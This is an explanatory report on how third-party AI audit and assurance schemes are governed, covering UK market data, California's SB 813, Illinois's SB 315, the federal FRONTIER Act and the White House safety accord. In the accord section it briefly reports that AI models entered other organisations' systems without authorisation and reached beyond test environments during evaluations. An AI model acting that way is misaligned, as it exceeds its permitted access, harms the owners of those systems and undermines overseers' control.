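# Governance structures for third-party AI audit and assurance schemes

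## What an AI assurance scheme is and who does what in it

AI assurance means assessing an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reporting how far others can rely on it. A third-party AI assurance scheme is the set of institutions that decides who may audit AI systems and the companies behind them, which companies must undergo an audit, who pays for it, and who checks the auditors. Other industries have long had such schemes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and proposes regular audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

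### The information problem

An employer might want to buy software that ranks job applicants. The developer claims the rankings are accurate and not biased against any group, but the employer sees only the rankings. To test the claim, the employer would need a large set of past applications, someone who can analyse them, and probably some of the training data, which the developer may treat as a trade secret.

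More openness from developers would only partly help. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to keep many safety and security details confidential, and note that outsiders often need expert help to interpret the rest. Companies rarely publish the exact conditions of a test or disclose whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. A developer's own safety claims are also weak evidence, because the company judging whether a product is safe enough also wants to sell it soon.

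Buyers and careful developers both suffer when buyers cannot judge the quality of an AI system. Careful developers pay for testing and safeguards, while a careless competitor can make the same claims for less. The market then rewards developers who skimp on quality, which economists call adverse selection. Frontier Economics, in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, lists this kind of information gap among four barriers that keep the UK assurance market below its potential.

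An outside audit should close the gap, but the employer then has to judge the auditor, and careful and lax audits can end in certificates that look alike. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found no system for checking whether assurance products and services on the UK market can identify and reduce harm. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) also cites a World Privacy Forum review in which 38% of the AI governance tools reviewed mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could themselves lead to harm. The 35 members of the public in DSIT's focus groups had little interest in studying assurance methods and looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark.

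A dispute over security audits suggests what can go wrong with such shortcuts. In March 2026 IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) described a whistleblower's allegation that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, fabricated evidence for two common security attestations, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and steered customers to audit firms that approved reports without real testing. If that is true, hundreds of companies may hold attestations that mean little. Delve denies it, saying that it supplied standard templates and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. The allegation is unproven and does not concern AI audits, but the worry about cheap security audits extends beyond Delve. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, urged company boards to question the reliability of low-cost "SOC audit mills".

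### Audits, evaluations and the parties who do them

People in the field use "audit" loosely, so a few related terms need defining. An evaluation measures or describes a property of an AI system or organisation, such as how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as that the developer retests the tool every three months. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for any work that involves evaluation or verification.

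An audit is an assessment against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, adds that the criteria must exist before the audit starts, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. A benchmark score alone is therefore an evaluation, not an audit, which also requires someone to state in advance what score is good enough and someone to report whether the system reached it.

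Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, which Brundage and colleagues propose to grade with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor has checked enough to rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the first level the highest that current practice reaches and the top two not yet feasible.

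Who does the assessing matters as much as the method, and ISO/IEC distinguish three positions:

- First-party assessment is work by the provider itself. It stays first-party even if the provider hires an outside consultant, as long as the provider controls the work.
- Second-party assessment is work by someone with a user's interest in the product. An employer that tests the hiring tool before buying it belongs here. So, less obviously, does a regulator enforcing product law on behalf of consumers.
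- Third-party assessment is work by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. Impartiality, meaning freedom from bias and conflicts of interest, is separate, so an auditor can qualify as a third party and still have a reason to please the company that pays it. The AI field uses "third party" even more loosely. Brundage and colleagues count testing by the UK and US governments' AI institutes as third-party assessment, although a public body acting for users is arguably closer to a second party.

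### Registration, certification, accreditation and designation

These four words describe different kinds of official standing, and sellers and buyers often mix them up.

| Status | What it means | Who grants it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | An auditor appears on a public list after supplying set information, usually without a test of competence | Whoever keeps the list | A bias auditor files its name, owners and methods |
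| Certification | A person, process, system or organisation meets a standard | A certification body | A developer's way of managing AI meets an international standard |
| Accreditation | A certifier or auditing firm is competent and impartial | An accreditation body | A certifier passes an examination of its staff and procedures |
| Designation | A named organisation may carry out assessments with an official status | A government | A regulator approves a private laboratory to test products |

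Accreditation is one level above certification. It applies to assessors, not to product developers, so a developer that advertises itself as "accredited" has probably confused the two. None of these terms implies a remedy if things go wrong, and ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee. A company's own statement that it meets a standard is called a declaration.

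In the professions, "registration" can mean something much stricter than being put on a list. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which favours building an assurance profession first, uses "professional registration" for a scheme in which an authority tests an individual's skills and experience against professional standards.

Designation is already used outside AI. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes how the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, recognises private laboratories to assess products used at work. The laboratories must meet two international standards and OSHA's own policies, and OSHA continues to audit them after recognising them. The US telecoms regulator similarly approves private bodies to certify radio equipment, and requires them to re-test samples and report to it each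 year. In US legislation on AI, a private body that a government designates or licenses to assess AI risks is called an independent verification organization (IVO).

### A hiring tool's path through the chain

Suppose the developer of the hiring tool is British and wants a certificate to show employers. The following illustration uses existing institutions.

The chain starts with standard-setters such as ISO and IEC, which publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems (the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to run its AI work). An accreditor, which in the UK is the national accreditation service, UKAS, then examines whether a certifier can judge companies competently, impartially and consistently. When DSIT published its roadmap in September 2025, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for certifiers working with ISO/IEC 42001.

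The certifier is the auditor. Within an agreed scope, it compares the developer's written policies with the standard and checks whether the developer follows them. If satisfied, it issues a certificate and adds the developer and the scope to a published list. It later repeats the checks and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The developer is the auditee and has to give the auditor access to its records and staff. A relying party is anyone who acts on an audit result, such as the employer who buys the tool because of the certificate, an insurer who uses the certificate to set a premium, or an applicant who agrees to the screening because the employer mentions the certificate.

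The employer has learned from the certificate that the developer manages its AI work in an orderly way. The certificate does not cover the rankings, and a well-run company can still sell a tool that marks older applicants down. To check the rankings, the employer needs an audit of the tool itself. The British Standards Institution, for example, sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, and uses another standard, ISO/IEC 24027, to measure bias. Carnahan and Phelps make the same point with the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers only the safety of the cord does not help a buyer worried about the heating element.

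Practical obstacles can narrow the scope further. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a 2021 audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics in which the auditors examined only one product because they lacked the access to study how it worked with other tools.

There are two further roles, the scheme owner and the oversight body. "Scheme owner" is ISO/IEC's term for the organisation that writes and maintains the rules. It can be a government, a trade association or even a certifier, and it need not run the scheme day to day. The oversight body admits, inspects and disciplines the auditors. In the hiring example the accreditor does much of this, while in the workplace-products scheme OSHA does it directly. Checks on accreditors rely partly on first-party statements. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with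 a standard written for them, and that many also assess one another.

### The supply of auditors

The UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated in November 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK, which gives an indication of how many organisations could act as auditors. These firms employed about 12,572 people and produced £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), roughly the value of a firm's output minus what it buys in.

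The number of independent auditors is much smaller. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in AI assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that also sell assurance, and 33 are companies that adopt AI and do the assurance in-house. Much of what these firms sell is advice, training and software rather than audits. DSIT attributes the large share of developers to the same information problem, since they can see how a model was developed and outsiders mostly cannot. Its roadmap a year later described third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap also lists 161 "UK-based assurance firms" alongside the 524, so totals depend a good deal on which firms are counted.

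The number of specialist AI assurance firms has grown from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* counted 5,862 AI companies, about 70 for each specialist firm that might audit them. Forecasts of the assurance market's future size vary too widely to plan around. DSIT's first report projected £6.53 billion in GVA by 2035, while the roadmap projected £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption fall.

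The trade association techUK was still using the 2024 market figures in September 2026. Its *One year on*, which announced a conference on the roadmap's first year, noted that the sector had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set and uphold standards, though a consortium was working on a framework and a code of ethics. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that several factors also limit demand for assurance services in that sector.

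The August 2026 scoping review by Davis and colleagues uses published work to give a partial view of what auditors do, which market counts leave out. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that audit, or propose to audit, how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. They compared these 58 with what the aerospace industry expects of an audit, including an independent external auditor and a systematic process that follows a recognised standard.

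Most of the 58 documents lacked an external, independent auditor, and over half did not specify an auditor's role. Nearly three-quarters used an internal approach, which Davis and colleagues attribute partly to developers and managers having access to the data and the model. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Instead, the documents contained more than 28 approaches, aimed at 33 qualities ranging from accuracy to trust.

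These numbers describe academic research, not commercial audit practice. About two-thirds of the documents propose a method without applying an existing one, the searches date from November 2024, and academic databases miss much of what commercial auditors do for clients. The three-quarters figure is also imprecise, because several roles share the work in many of the audits, and end-users lead some of them. These limitations do less to explain the finding on standards, which is that researchers who design AI audits have mostly written their own criteria. A relying party therefore has no common measure for comparing two such audits.

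### The decisions a designer faces

Anyone who sets up a scheme has to settle these matters, in roughly this order:

1. Whether participation is voluntary and, if so, what reward draws companies in. One candidate is a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a company that has met a condition such as holding a certificate.
2. Whether the law requires audits, from which companies, and what happens to those that ignore it.
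3. Who may audit, and whether admission takes registration, certification, accreditation or designation.
4. Whether one central body runs the system or several bodies compete.
5. Who chooses the auditor for each company, and who pays.
6. Which fees or levies fund the registry and the oversight body.
7. Which ties between auditor and auditee the rules forbid, and which they merely require both sides to disclose.
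8. How the oversight body inspects and disciplines auditors, and how much of what they find it publishes.
9. How much a certificate should promise, given what certification does to trust and to the adoption of AI.

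## Voluntary schemes and the rewards that draw companies in

The designer of an audit scheme first has to decide whether companies must take part. California's law on independent verification organizations (IVOs) and the White House accord on AI safety, both from September 2026, let companies choose. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, starting in 2028. A voluntary scheme has to offer companies something in return for the cost and exposure of an audit. The possible rewards so far are a better reputation, easier sales, cheaper insurance, a stronger position in court and, most generous of all, protection from lawsuits.

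### Why leave companies free to stay out

Voluntary schemes can start quickly because they don't have to wait for a legislature to act. Six AI companies signed the White House accord in September 2026 and agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord came together quickly partly because it left the hard details for later. Legislation has been slower. Illinois enacted its audit law in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028, and California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to work out how auditors will apply for official status.

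Immature standards are another reason to wait before requiring audits. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe evaluation methods as still maturing and note that the states and the federal government have yet to agree on the criteria an IVO would apply. They also cite research showing that current tests mostly measure what text models can do and neglect the effects on users and society. A legislature that required audits today would have to pick a test before anyone knew which tests predict harm. A private standard is also easier to correct than a statute. The audit firm Sensiba reports that AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), changes every quarter to keep up with new research and incidents.

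In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that several private certifiers should try different methods of overseeing AI developers, because no one yet knows which is best. Companies could decline all of the certifiers and remain under ordinary liability law, so the arrangement as a whole would also have to be more attractive to them than the existing system.

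Companies with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme. Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluation of frontier models now depends on the goodwill of a few developers, who largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing and what the public sees. They cite reports of developers restricting access to details of their models and giving evaluators very little time.

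A weak company can also join and pick a lenient auditor. Buyers can rarely tell that the auditor was lenient, and the certificate may then attract worse companies than average, as some web trust seals did. Larger rewards bring in more companies, but they also make a certificate more valuable to a company that could not earn one honestly. A designer who raises the reward therefore has to supervise the auditors more strictly.

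### Reputation and sales

Ball expects reputation to matter a great deal to frontier developers, who hope to sell tools that automate office work to large companies, some in regulated industries. He thinks a certificate with some government backing could influence developers more than an ordinary fine would. Companies do advertise certification. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, announced in May 2026 that it was the first platform of its kind to earn AIUC-1 certification (Fieldguide, 2026).

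The public seems to like the idea of IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues cite polling by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the concept and 70% called it an important first step. But hardly anyone has dealt with an IVO yet, so respondents were judging only the idea. A certificate also improves a company's reputation whether the audit was strict or lax, so reputation won't steer companies towards demanding certifiers unless buyers can tell certifiers apart.

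A customer who refuses to buy without a certificate gives a company a more concrete reason to get one. This makes a formally voluntary scheme effectively mandatory for that seller. Governments could apply this pressure on a large scale because they buy so much software. An early draft of California's bill would have required a state commission to recommend purchasing requirements for AI, but the legislature later removed that task. The enacted law requires the state to publish a notice that its criteria are not a recommendation of any AI system.

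Purchasing requirements work best when the certificate covers what the buyer will use. Kalkar and colleagues describe a model that drafts emails at one company and screens job applicants at another, and say that only the screening may warrant an IVO. They want each finding to apply to a particular version of a system in a particular setting, and to lapse when the developer updates the model. This would protect buyers better than a general endorsement of a developer, but companies would need audits more often.

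Buyers cannot press a developer to get certified before it has something to sell them. If a company uses a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, for instance, no customer can ask for a certificate during that time.

### Insurance and the AIUC-1 certificate

Insurers could reward certification by charging certified companies less or refusing to cover others. Because an insurer pays when a system it covers causes harm, it would lose money if it relied on certificates from lax auditors. Of the parties that might reward a certificate, insurers therefore have one of the clearest reasons to check the auditor's work.

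Insurers also need information before they will cover a risk at all. Ball recounts how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left American vaccine and aircraft makers, day-care providers and municipalities unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get any. AI developers and their customers could face the same difficulty, and reliable audits would supply some of the information insurers need.

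Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is the start-up behind AIUC-1. In 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, announced a joint offering that they presented as a response to urgent demand. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the offering combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's security and related controls, with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of the company's AI agents and a retest every quarter.

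The retests matter because an assessment soon goes out of date. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, this happens because an agent can behave differently depending on its context, its tools and the responses it gets from other systems. Fieldguide says the certificate covers data protection, limits on what the agent may do, resistance to attack and prevention of errors. A business about to let an agent handle its clients' files would want this information, and so would an insurer deciding whether to cover the agent's mistakes.

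Most of the people who describe this demand sell the service. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which certified Fieldguide and was the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1. Sensiba has provisional accreditation for the same work. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* covers a joint report that calls the accounting profession ideally placed to meet the demand. Fieldguide's decision to seek certification is some evidence of real interest among companies that sell AI, but there is little public evidence on insurers, particularly on how much a certificate lowers a premium. The joint offering also relies partly on SOC 2, one of the attestations that Delve allegedly helped companies obtain without real testing.

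When a scheme rewards companies with strong protection from lawsuits, they need less insurance. This weakens the insurer's role as a second check on the auditor.

### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

Ball proposes a safe harbour in detail. A legislature would create a commission to license private certifiers. A developer could opt in to one of them, meet its published technical standards for safety and security, and undergo a yearly audit. In exchange, no one could sue the developer in tort (the law that lets people claim compensation for wrongful injury) over harm that users cause by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's chatbot to defraud pensioners, the pensioners could sue the criminal but not the developer.

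The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud by a model that escapes from a test. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply, and a developer that acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose the protection. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, though he presents the views as his own. His case depends on several premises, each open to dispute.

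**Courts are bad at setting rules for AI development.** Ball argues that liability law already applies to AI developers to some extent, so without new legislation, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI will set the first real standards. Most cases settle or are dismissed, which leaves few precedents, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Victims receive only about half of the compensation that courts award, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Under the US government's compensation programme for vaccine injuries, victims receive an estimated 85%. Ball also worries that one bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China.

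The comparison with vaccines supports the proposal less than it appears to, because the vaccine programme pays injured people without a lawsuit, whereas Ball's plan contains no compensation fund. The defrauded pensioners would lose even their slow and expensive claim against the developer. Ball also acknowledges that court-made law has the advantage of adapting to harms that have actually happened. A certifier has to anticipate harms, and a developer would keep its protection even if the certifier's standards had missed the danger.

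Ball compares AI to platforms such as electricity and the telephone network, and thinks it will become just as basic to the economy. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and it would make little sense to blame an electricity supplier for a crime committed with a computer. Negligence lawsuits usually depend on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Because all human action involves intelligence, Ball questions whether there is any harm that a company selling intelligence could not have foreseen.

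A developer can do far more about misuse than an electricity supplier can. It can train a model to refuse certain requests and, if it runs the model on its own servers, watch for suspicious use. Ball lists both safeguards among the tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility. That is a reason to keep some liability on the developer. Ball also notes that many protected platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. His scheme would be voluntary, but a developer that refused oversight would not get the protection.

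**The protection is valuable enough to make developers join.** This depends on how much liability they would otherwise face, which Ball expects courts or legislatures to settle over time. A developer that expects lenient courts has little to gain from a certificate. Ball also considers weaker protections, such as a full safe harbour only for incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, or a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. He concedes that a presumption might persuade fewer companies to join.

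Without some safeguard, developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Ball proposes to keep certifiers strict with the threat of losing their licences. The commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all of its clients would immediately lose their protection. If companies A and B both use a certifier known to be lax, and it loses its licence after one of B's models causes a major disaster, A loses its safe harbour too. This gives A a reason to avoid that certifier from the start.

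Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it could fail. Company A may not know how the certifier treats B, because audits involve confidential information. The threat is also most believable against small certifiers, whose failure would matter least. The commission might hesitate to use its power against a certifier with many large clients, since doing so would immediately expose much of the industry to lawsuits.

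### How California's SB 813 shrank

California considered a similar bargain. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records, until legislators replaced its text with a plan for certifying AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out the successive versions, and the main changes were these:

| Stage | Who would give auditors official status | What a certificate or audit would do in court |
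|---|---|---|
| First AI version | The Attorney General | Give the developer an affirmative defence |
| Next amendment | The Attorney General | Create a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| First commission version | A new AI Standards and Safety Commission | Nothing |
| Later commission versions | The Business and Consumer Services Agency, with the commission writing the criteria | Nothing at first, then count as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |
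| Enacted law | The Government Operations Agency | Count as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Under the affirmative defence, a developer could have defeated a claim by proving that its system held a certificate when the injury happened. The presumption was weaker, because a court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Both applied to personal injury and property damage that the AI caused, without Ball's restriction to misuse by customers.

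The rest of the bill changed just as much. The first commission version barred commissioners from owning shares in AI companies, except through funds, and from working for an IVO for a year after leaving. It also let the commission revoke an IVO's status if a system the IVO had verified caused the kind of material harm the IVO was supposed to check for. The later commission versions gave two of the seven seats to businesses that develop or deploy AI, and had the commission write two tiers of standards for AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety. The legislature then dropped the commission and both tiers. The power to charge applicants a fee, which earlier drafts had included, was also removed.

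A late draft defined an IVO as an auditor with no financial dependence on the company it assesses. The final wording rules out only operational and management dependence. It lets the assessed company pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

Some summaries still describe the older versions of the bill. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, but the summary at the top of the page describes the commission and its fees, which are not in the law. That summary is marked as verified on September 15, 2026. The state Senate approved the final version 37–0 on August 30, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9.

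The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives the Government Operations Agency another year to publish application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs, and procedures for suspending or removing them. Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the year by which IVOs must obtain their designation, but the deadline in the text applies to the agency's own work. When the agency writes its criteria, it must consider at least whether an applicant:

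- assesses the risks of an AI system in operation and identifies the metrics and methods behind the assessment;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones;
- stays independent of the company it assesses and free from that company's control.

Applicants must also explain which benchmarks and methods they plan to use. Grounds for suspension include misleading statements in an application or audit report, poor records, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding or governance. It may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

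The law does not require companies to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The remaining legal reward is a single sentence that makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, but not decisive, in a lawsuit over harm from AI. A judge would probably have let a developer mention a serious audit even without that sentence.

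The sentence is also loosely drafted. It applies to any audit performed in accordance with "a standard identified under this chapter", so a developer could claim the benefit without using a designated IVO. It is also unclear which standards qualify. The wording comes from the versions in which a commission would have published standards for AI systems, whereas the agency now only has to identify existing standards as it writes its criteria for auditors. Courts may have to settle the question. Injured people may also use the sentence against developers, because an audit report that describes an unrepaired weakness is relevant too. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against commissioning the audit.

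California will therefore have a way to recognise competent auditors but very little to make companies hire them. Demand will have to come from buyers, insurers or other laws. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, but only SB 813 offers them a mark of expertise.

Other states are trying smaller steps. Connecticut passed HB 5222 four months before California's SB 813, although McNerney's office describes SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the nation. Kalkar and colleagues report that HB 5222 sets up a pilot in which the state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. The pilot is narrower than California's open-ended designation, and common standards should make it easier to compare the IVOs. Virginia has asked its Technology and Science Commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful.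 A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would create a voluntary licence for organisations that can show independence from the AI industry and rigorous methods.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) has no legal reward attached. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord to a series of incidents at three of the companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

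The signed document is two pages long and bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems.
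2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. "An independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. According to Mascellino, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it says legislation may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies presumably gain some public goodwill and hope for less pressure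 for regulation. They get most of those benefits by signing, and a strict audit adds little.

Desai objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the outside assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the major risks. She proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of their work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit if these became requirements, as the article partly discloses. Still, her description of the gap fits the accord's wording.

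The phrase "auditor or evaluator" leaves a further gap, because an evaluator, unlike an auditor, can report a result without criteria for what is good enough. The test of whether controls operate "as intended" also does not specify whose intentions count. If the developer's intentions count, a company with modest controls that work as planned could receive a clean report.

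## Mandatory audits: what the law requires and what companies then did

The main argument for legally required audits is that companies with the weakest safeguards can stay out of a voluntary scheme. A legal requirement can also cover a developer that uses a powerful model internally and has no customers to demand a certificate.

A mandate also creates steady demand, so audit firms can hire and train specialists knowing that clients must come back every year. Illinois requires large developers to hire auditors but has no official list to choose from, the reverse of California's problem. The public seems to favour mandates. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed AI development.

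### Objections to compulsion

Audits take money and staff time, and fixed costs burden small companies most. Legislators can avoid much of this burden by exempting small companies, as Illinois does, and by exempting low-risk uses. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which systems need an outside check based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, how independently the system acts and whether existing oversight already covers it. They think the developer's own testing is enough for many systems.

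A company that doesn't want an audit will look for the cheapest report that satisfies the law. Whether this defeats the audit's purpose depends on what the law requires the auditor to find out and whether the auditor can get the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its own algorithmic system, failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data. They propose letting auditors report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company gains nothing by withholding it.

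The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and Kalkar and colleagues note that it overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators they already hire. If a mandate takes effect before there are enough auditors, companies will either wait in a queue or hire unqualified firms. Auditing a handful of frontier developers takes far fewer auditors than auditing every employer with a hiring tool, so a legislature can start with a narrow mandate. It can also delay the audits, as Illinois did by leaving about 18 months between enactment and the first ones.

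**Standards fixed too early.** A statute that names a particular test may be out of date within a year. Supporters of the federal FRONTIER Act, a bill described below, say a law can set the goal and leave the method to the auditors. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing IVOs instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom makes the same argument and adds that competing IVOs could improve their methods over time. Leaving the method to auditors does avoid locking an outdated test into law, but two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and the company could pick the one it preferred.

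### Illinois and the bills in Congress

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to add a yearly outside audit. It did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws.

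Congress has considered several versions of an audit requirement. The first was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), its audit section would have required large developers to hire IVOs licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. IAPP's *A View from DC* calls the plan a dramatic expansion of the Illinois requirement, with audits twice a year and a liability shield for the IVOs.

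The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Representative Chip Roy, a member of Obernolte's own party, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

Obernolte and Trahan then reworked the Commerce Department parts of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They had narrowed the preemption of state laws after seven weeks of feedback, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. In a statement also carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called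 the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but asked for clearer auditing provisions and wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

| Law or bill | Companies covered | How often | What the outside assessor judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Yearly, from 2028 | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own safety framework |
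| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Twice a year | Compliance with the law, and catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text), large developers | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Yearly | Compliance with the developer's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text), very large developers | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | At least every six months, in addition to the yearly audit | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

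None of these federal proposals has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that none of the AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

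Two further proposals appeared in the week of December 4, 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ on who does the testing:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and would rely on IVOs for the evaluations.
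- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also use IVOs, and has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE draft would avoid one problem of private auditing, because government evaluators don't depend on a developer for their next contract. It would also require the government to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

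### Which companies a mandate covers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Both numbers are fairly easy to check, and together they probably limit the act to a handful of companies.

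Under the revenue test, a start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model as powerful as any on the market and avoid the audit because it has little revenue yet. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) mostly closes this gap by counting what a developer spends on AI, although a developer with under $50 million in revenue over three years would still be exempt.

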